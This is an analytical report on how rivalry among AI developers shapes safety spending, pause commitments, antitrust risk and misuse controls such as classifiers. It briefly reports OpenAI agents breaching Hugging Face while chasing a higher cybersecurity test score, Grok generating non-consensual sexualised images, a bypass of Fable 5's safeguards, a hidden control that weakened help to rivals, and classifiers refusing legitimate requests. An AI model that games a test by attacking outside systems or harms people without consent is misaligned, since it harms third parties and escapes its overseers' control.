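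The system cards that developers publish with new models describe tests and safeguards but not what they cost. Independent ratings are also a weak guide to spending. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI, gave no developer better than a C+ in the 2025 editions of its AI Safety Index. Its graders relied largely on published documents and companies' answers to a survey, so a company could improve its grade by disclosing more without spending more.

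Even full accounts would be hard to interpret, because a lot of safety work also improves or protects the product. Guarding a model's weights, the numbers someone would need to run a copy, makes the model harder for criminals to steal and also keeps the developer's most valuable trade secret from competitors. A developer might, for example, spend $400 million on guarding its weights, $500 million on training its models to follow instructions and $100 million on checking whether they would help someone make a biological weapon. Its safety budget would be $1 billion if it counted everything, but $100 million if it left out work with a commercial use.

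The number of staff a developer moves to safety work can also overstate how much it gives up. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, noted that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Anthropic loses any capability improvements those researchers would otherwise have made, but alignment research can also make a model more useful, which offsets part of the loss.

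Outside evaluators may eventually supply better figures on safety spending. Anthropic has begun giving them access similar to an employee's so that they can check whether it follows its safety practices. They could also record how many people and how much computing power the company devotes to safety. If several developers allowed this and used the same definitions, researchers could compare safety budgets before and after a rival's launch. For now, the best evidence comes from decisions for which developers cited rivals as a reason.

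### OpenAI's clause on rivals' safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires before it releases a model with dangerous capabilities. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause under which it may adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI reasoned that its own safeguards prevent less harm once people can get the same dangerous capability elsewhere. Under its conditions for any adjustment, it must first confirm that the risk has really changed, and it must announce the adjustment publicly. The adjustment must not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must stay stricter than the other developer's.

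Being stricter than the laxest developer is a low bar. If OpenAI's safeguards stood at 90 on a hypothetical scale from 0 to 100 and a rival released a system at 40, OpenAI could drop to 41 and still meet that condition. If every developer adopted the same clause, the laxest one would determine how far the others could lower their safeguards. The condition about overall risk offers more protection, but OpenAI judges whether it has met it. The clause is evidence of how OpenAI planned to respond to a lax rival, but it does not show that OpenAI has weakened a safeguard because of one.

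### Anthropic's revised promise to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to stop training or releasing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a policy that separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks all developers should do. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

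*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a June essay on recursive self-improvement in which Anthropic made a similar argument. The company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. It wrote that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is", and that letting the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe".

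This argument is reasonable for a developer that really is more careful than its rivals. But as Felstead points out, each developer may believe this about itself and keep going. If four developers all think they are the most careful, at least three are wrong. A promise to stop also matters most when rivals won't stop, which is when the revised policy requires less of Anthropic than the old one did.

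Public appeals have not solved this problem. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed a Future of Life Institute letter asking every developer to pause training its most powerful models for six months, but no developer paused. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace. The signatories were well placed to observe this pressure, but their statement doesn't show which decisions the pressure changed.

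### The six-week training delay

Anthropic did slow down by itself later that year, though not by much. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei revealed the delay on November 30. The company had put off pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it then had, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

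The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the three-developer scenario in Gan's race model, estimated a much smaller effect. In its modelling, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, and any better training methods it discovers will be ready to use in January.

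Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The table compares Lifland's estimates with those in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which are about artificial superintelligence (ASI).

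| Measure | AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | AI that automates nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait for each new model | About 2 months later | About 3.5 months later | 126 days later |
| 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months later | About 5 months later | No estimate |

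Lifland gives a single range, 3.5 to 5 months, for the effect of a 60- to 90-day wait on white-collar automation. The table matches 3.5 months to the 60-day wait and 5 months to the 90-day wait, which is an assumption. A 14-day wait has more effect than a six-week delay because the wait applies to every new model, while the delay happens once. Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they don't independently confirm each other.

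The estimate of 2 to 3 days also leaves out better security and alignment, the benefit Amodei gave as the main reason for the delay. If the extra six weeks prevented someone from stealing the next model, they would be worth far more than a few days' postponement.

Critics thought Anthropic had offered too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. Lifland wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. Karpf (2026) had already remarked in September, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

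Investors did not seem alarmed by the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), which cites Reuters. If investors had expected Anthropic to lose its position because of the delay, the price should have fallen. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have thought the company would benefit from the industry-wide rules Amodei proposed in the same essay.

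Anthropic was also freer than most companies to delay. It had the largest share of the business market and, according to Mowshowitz, $131 billion on hand. Its founders keep control through a special class of shares. A developer with less money or more impatient owners might not have risked even a six-week delay. The delay is consistent with the race models' prediction that firms will voluntarily slow down modestly but not substantially.

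### Competing to be the safer developer

Competition can also encourage safety, and Amodei (2026) says Anthropic's strategy depends on this effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and market pressure leads others to copy it. His main example is recruitment. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

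Competition for researchers could be a strong incentive to invest in safety, because good AI researchers are scarce. Suppose a safety practice costs $20 million a year and attracts ten researchers, each worth $3 million a year more to the company than the person it would otherwise have hired. The company gains $30 million a year, which is more than the practice costs. A monopolist would gain less, because researchers who disliked its practices would have nowhere else to do the same work.

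The evidence for this is Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's account of his own company's success. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that job candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of the practice's importance. He also objects that Anthropic encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence while encouraging them to be safer. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead gives a company more influence on others' practices but also speeds up the whole field.

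Business customers may reward safety too, at least where it makes a model more reliable. Amodei says customers sometimes influence rivals the same way recruits do. Anthropic presents itself as a careful developer and has the largest share of the business market, which fits his account. But businesses may have chosen its models because they were better at the work, so its market share doesn't show how much safety contributed.

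Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts it in the short term, but says at other times it doesn't.

A serious failure can also make a developer slow down. In 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei later cited the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down, and said Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

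The pause shows that a developer will sometimes stop training despite close competition. It doesn't show that customers punished OpenAI. Researchers could check whether they did by comparing OpenAI's business sales with its rivals' before and after the incident became public.

### Slowing down together

If all the leading developers slowed down at once, none would lose ground to the others. Amodei's September plan had three steps: each developer would admit outside evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. He asked the American government for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law to allow some of the necessary conversations.

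According to the lawsuit described in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably that day. Hassabis had already proposed a standards body, according to SmarterX's company blog. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

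The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead, a legal researcher, argues that the risk of a coordinated pause depends on its form:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because the developers have made no agreement |
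| Each developer hires the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Moderate, because one developer's failed test can hold back another's products |
| The developers formally agree to pause | High, because a court may see it as a plain limit on output |
| A law requires developers to pause | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

A pause is more likely to hold if developers commit to it, notify each other of dangerous results, check compliance and penalise cheating. But the same steps would help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

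Safety may not be an accepted defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from them.

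Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, 2026. They claim that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which makes paid subscriptions less valuable. They rely on public statements, not leaked documents, and describe the alleged deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, and they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

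A successful antitrust plaintiff can collect three times the loss. If a court found that the slowdown had reduced the value of 30 million subscriptions by $1 a month for a year, the loss would be $360 million and the companies would owe $1.08 billion. Even a weak case might therefore discourage cooperation. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, warned before the lawsuit that the mere possibility of enforcement can deter cautious companies from working together on safety.

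Other lawyers think the companies have more freedom than this suggests. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already provides several ways to do joint safety work. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on new guidance for collaborations between competitors. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, replied that collaboration can help competition. ProMarket reports plans for a centre where AI companies could share information about security threats.

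In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, to detect Chinese competitors who were copying their models' abilities by collecting the models' answers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). This cooperation protects the companies' business, so it doesn't show that they would cooperate on safety if it reduced their sales.

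### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Many American officials suspect that AI companies want protection from competition. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a similar reaction from the administration. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption.

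Critics outside the government agree. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it down. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Keeping that advantage makes it easier for developers to agree to coordinate, but it is also what a smaller competitor would fear.

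President Trump made nearly the opposite objection, predicting that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Each objection could be right about different rules. A safety requirement with a high fixed cost could bankrupt a small developer and leave a large one with fewer competitors.

Some of Anthropic's actions and positions are hard to explain as attempts to protect itself. It admitted outside evaluators and delayed its training without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Amodei also opposes weakening companies' existing liability for the harm they cause, and wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. A company that wanted only protection would probably have asked for less liability in return for accepting regulation. These choices burden Anthropic, though they don't prove that its motives are unselfish.

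*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on September 29, 2026. The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Karpf's objection to Anthropic's evaluators also applies here. Supervisors inside banks have influence because the government can punish a bank that ignores them.

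Competition from China would also limit an agreement among American companies. Amodei thinks that slowing down for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he estimates that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A slowdown that long could erase the lead unless China slowed down too or American export controls held it back. Lifland thinks safety requires slowing down for many years, which would make an international agreement even more important.

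How much a slowdown protects the leader depends on what it limits. If every developer had to work at half speed, a company three months behind would need six months to reach the leader's present position, so the leader would keep its advantage for longer. If models instead had to pass independent safety tests before exceeding a set level of capability, the rule would hold back the leader first and let the others catch up. That would make the market more competitive, but it would also leave more companies able to build dangerous models.

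## Misuse controls when a laxer AI model is available

When several companies can build dangerous models, one company's misuse controls stop only the people who can't get the same help elsewhere. A fraudster refused by one chatbot can try another within seconds, much as people banned from Twitter could move to Gab. A developer may therefore be less willing to pay for controls when its rivals are lax.

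### What the controls cost honest users

A developer can train its model to refuse harmful requests. It can also run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. It can check who its users are and reserve the model's most dangerous abilities for people it has vetted.

Misuse controls inconvenience honest users. A classifier can't reliably distinguish a security engineer who wants to fix a software flaw from a criminal who wants to exploit it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though they are probably harmless. A wider margin stops more attackers who disguise what they want, but also more engineers.

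Because misuse is rare, even an accurate classifier blocks more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are malicious, and a classifier blocks 90% of those and 1% of the legitimate ones. For every million requests, it blocks 90 malicious ones and almost 10,000 legitimate ones, about 111 times as many.

The victim of a cyberattack is usually not a customer of the developer whose model helped the attacker. Customers experience misuse controls mainly as mistaken refusals and delays, and they can switch to a rival that refuses less. To keep them, a developer has to weaken its controls or make its classifiers more accurate.

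### A displacement calculation

Let *a* be the share of all misuse attempts that people make on one developer's model, and *b* the share of these that it blocks. Let *t* be the share of blocked users who try a laxer model, and *g* the share of those whom the laxer model helps. Then

net reduction in misuse = *a* × *b* × (1 − *t* × *g*)

Suppose a developer receives 40% of all misuse attempts and blocks 90% of them, or 36% of the total. If users retry 70% of the blocked attempts on a laxer model, and it serves 80% of those, about 20% of all attempts succeed there instead. The net reduction in misuse is then about 16% of all attempts. The table shows the net reduction under other assumptions.

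| Situation | Net reduction in misuse |
|---|---|
| One developer blocks, and the laxer model is equally capable | 16% |
| One developer blocks, and the laxer model can do only half as much harm | 26% |
| Developers with 80% of attempts share a standard, and lax models remain outside it | 32% |
| Every developer blocks 90% | 84% |
| A single developer blocks 90%, and no other model exists | 90% |

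Under the fourth row's assumption that blocked users try one more model, which serves 10% of them, a common standard reduces misuse almost as much as a monopoly. The share of attempts covered by the controls matters more than the number of firms, because a monopoly over 80% of attempts would also reduce misuse by only 32% if a lax model handled the rest.

Persistent attackers are an exception. Someone who tries ten models, each with an independent 90% chance of blocking the request, has a 65% chance that at least one will help. A single developer could recognise an account that kept making the same request, but ten developers would have to share information to notice the pattern, as card companies do about merchants they have dropped.

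A public-spirited developer should also be willing to spend less on controls when some of the misuse they block moves to other models. If it would spend $8 million to prevent all of that misuse, it should spend only about $3.5 million when 56% of it moves elsewhere. The controls still harm its honest customers as much as before. OpenAI used similar reasoning to justify its clause on rivals' safeguards.

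These percentages are invented. Developers can see which accounts they ban but not where those users go next, so *t* is hard to measure. There is better evidence about how lax and how capable the alternatives are.

### How controls differ between developers

*Unpredictable Safety* (2026) used 140 harmful scenarios to compare open-weight models with five closed models, which people can use only through a company's service. Four of the five closed models gave no practical help with corruption, election interference, environmental crime or trafficking. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, helped in 18.5% of the environmental crime scenarios, while the open-weight models helped in 85.7%.

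The closed models helped most often with scientific fraud (16.4% on average) and surveillance (9.4%), which the law defines less clearly. Their rates varied, and the older GPT-4.1 helped in 35% of the surveillance cases. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap between open and closed models, because the researchers accessed the closed ones through a GitHub coding product that adds its own protections.

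Users can remove any safeguards an open-weight model has at release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have altered thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The original developer can't monitor or recall these copies. For an attacker with the skill to run one, the share of requests served, *g*, may be close to 100%.

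Developers can make such models less useful for a particular harm by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which this filtering was ten times as effective at resisting harmful retraining as defences added later. Filtering may also remove abilities that honest users want.

Otherwise, the main limit on open-weight models is that they are less capable. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them had trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?* puts the general gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, so the private figures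 may be closer to the true gap.

A company that holds back a dangerous ability therefore delays wide access to it by perhaps half a year, if no other closed developer releases it sooner. Uren (2026) argues in a Lawfare newsletter, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that progress in open-weight models has overtaken the debate about restricting Anthropic's most capable model. Half a year could still be valuable if defenders use it to fix their software. They will need to install the fixes quickly. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could turn Firefox's published fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

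### Grok's images of real people

Elon Musk's company xAI offers its chatbot Grok both as a separate app and on X. In early January 2026, users were asking Grok to edit photographs of real women and children to make them appear undressed. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that researchers had found Grok was producing thousands of sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent. On X, the image tools had at first been free up to a daily limit.

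The people in the photographs could not protect themselves by choosing another chatbot. The customers were the people asking for the images, and many of them wanted weak controls. xAI also offered a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content.

In *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, Kapoor (2026) describes the restrictions that followed as an attempt to rein in that mode.

xAI's first restriction, on January 9, limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. The separate app still generated images for free, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Charging discourages casual abuse and makes users easier to identify, but it also let xAI earn money from those who continued.

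Governments wanted more than this. Dawn's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* reports that Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, Malaysia blocked it the day after, and California's attorney general opened an investigation. On January 14, X announced that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. This time the limit also covered paying subscribers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images*.

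Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026) credits regulators with forcing the change, and the order of events supports this. App stores are a less likely cause. A coalition of 28 civil society groups asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X, but it published its letters on the day X announced the new limits.

Competition may have contributed to the original policy, since a newer chatbot can attract users by allowing what others forbid, as the social networks Gab and Parler did. But Musk had also loosened X's rules on speech even though this drove advertisers away, so he may have preferred a permissive product. Growth in Grok's use would not show which explanation is right, because many people who tried the image tools were already on X and had not left a rival to use them. It is also unclear whether rivals tightened or loosened their image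 rules in response.

Displacement was probably less of a problem here than in the earlier calculation. Someone whom Grok refuses can use another image editor, but Grok answered requests on X, where other people could see the images. The same image made with a private tool does less harm unless the user also spreads it.

### Holding back Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It gave access to a limited group of security teams and makers of critical software through a programme called Project Glasswing. The public waited about two months for a model of the same class, longer than the six-week training delay Anthropic announced in November.

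Holding the model back cost Anthropic sales, but it also had commercial benefits. Organisations spent those two months lobbying for access, and by June the company had admitted more than 200, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). These organisations paid more than twice the price Anthropic later charged the public. In April, Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, suggested that the decision could benefit the company in the long run. Anthropic was then valued at about $380 billion. Its valuation was approaching $1 trillion when it filed to sell shares, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*.

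The rise in Anthropic's value shows that restraint did not ruin the company, but the rise could have come from sales of its coding tools and other business products rather than from restraint. Anthropic may also have lost few sales, because it might not have had the computing capacity to serve many more customers in April. In June, it was so short of capacity that it planned to take the public model out of ordinary subscriptions after two weeks.

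OpenAI responded by widening access rather than limiting a model to a few organisations. On April 14 it announced it would extend its programme for security work to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered the most trusted ones a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer refusals. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

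That was an implied criticism of Anthropic, but OpenAI had started the programme in February, so it wasn't simply a reaction to Mythos. OpenAI argued then that many models with similar abilities, including open-weight ones, would soon be available, and that defenders should have good tools first. So displacement can be an argument for giving honest users more access, as well as for relaxing controls on everyone.

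The protection Anthropic's restraint provided depends on how far Mythos was ahead of other models. In tests reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, a later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network with no active defences in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of other tests. If so, the restriction delayed access to abilities that a close rival soon had too.

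### Fable 5 and its safeguards

On June 9, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was available only to Glasswing members. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, but its requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry were sent to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, whenever classifiers detected a risk. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

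The classifiers affect some customers much more than the average suggests. A novelist might never notice them, while a biologist could hardly use the new model for work, because Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the cybersecurity safeguards. The wish to sell the model appears to have increased safety spending, because Anthropic had said it would not release the model without strong safeguards. Commercial pressure can have this effect only while a company keeps to such a condition or a government imposes one. The evidence comes from Anthropic's own account.

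Three days after the release, the American government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique revealed only routine security work, and that several weaker models, including a rival's open-weight model, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic's tests support the claim that the bypass added little danger, but the company had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion.

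Controls on one developer can also send customers to another. While Anthropic's models were unavailable, OpenAI updated its own restricted cybersecurity model, which scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5 (Axios, *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*, 2026). The government later asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026), which made the treatment of the two companies more similar.

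Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The suspension gave developers a reason to prefer too many refusals to too few. Fortune (2026) noted that investors now had to consider whether the government might switch off Anthropic's main product overnight.

Customers, however, pressed for less restrictive safeguards. In August Anthropic began passing about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model, saying it had trained its classifier to recognise harmless questions more precisely. In September it responded to complaints about refusals, cost and data sharing by releasing updated models that were less likely to trigger safeguards. The same day, OpenAI said it would initially limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its new Astra model to trusted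 testers, and warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

OpenAI tightened its controls while Anthropic was relaxing its own, so the two companies were not simply copying each other's weakest controls. Anthropic's change may also have reduced safety only slightly, because a classifier can block fewer students by mistake and still stop the same weapon-makers. Outside tests of the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests would show whether the reduction was small.

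Some of Fable 5's controls protected Anthropic as well as the public. One was meant to stop people from copying the model's abilities by collecting its answers. Another secretly made the model less effective at developing competing AI models. Anthropic estimated that this second control would affect about 0.03% of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, believed this was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind. Anthropic soon brought the control into line with its other safeguards. A developer that decides what counts as misuse can treat competing with it as misuse, just as a phone maker can use security checks to obstruct rival app stores.

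### Could other companies act as gatekeepers?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are well placed to check the customers of their cloud services who use AI, because all three sell access to Claude and know who pays. But OpenAI says it may have less information about who is using its models, and why, when people reach them through another company's platform. Anthropic dealt with this problem by requiring that all requests to Mythos-class models, including those made through cloud providers, be kept for 30 days so that it could look for patterns of misuse.

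Amazon's report on Fable 5 shows that a cloud provider can also test a developer's safeguards. Relying on cloud providers to do this would be risky, however. They earn money from use, as card processors do from risky merchants, so they might overlook misuse of a profitable service. A provider that also sells its own models, as Google does, might be too strict with a rival's.

Cloud providers can refuse to rent computers to people running dangerous open-weight models, but this doesn't stop people who can run the models on their own computers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the best models from no more than a year earlier. Sites that host open-weight models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can remove versions that someone has modified for harmful use. Bengio and colleagues consider such removals a significant barrier to casual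 misuse, but determined users can still find copies elsewhere.

App stores have less control over chatbots than over other phone software, because most chatbots also run in a web browser. Removing a chatbot's app would still make the chatbot harder to find and use. In Grok's case, the campaigners wanted Apple and Google to remove X as well, which would have affected millions of people who had never made such an image. Google also competes with Grok, so removing the apps could have looked like an attempt to weaken a rival.

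Card networks could threaten to cut off payments to any AI service that charges its users. xAI, for example, came to depend on card payments for Grok's image tools on X once it put them behind a subscription. But the removal of lawful games in 2025 suggests that vague payment rules would also block legitimate services. Card networks also have no influence over a free model that someone runs on their own computer.

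A common standard among developers would avoid some of these problems. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is. The rating would depend on how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

The first criterion accounts for displacement, since a bypass matters less if other models already give the same help. But it could also gradually lower standards. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can accumulate when each developer compares its release only with what is already available. If ten successive releases each raised the total risk by 5%, each might look acceptable, but together they would raise it by 63%.
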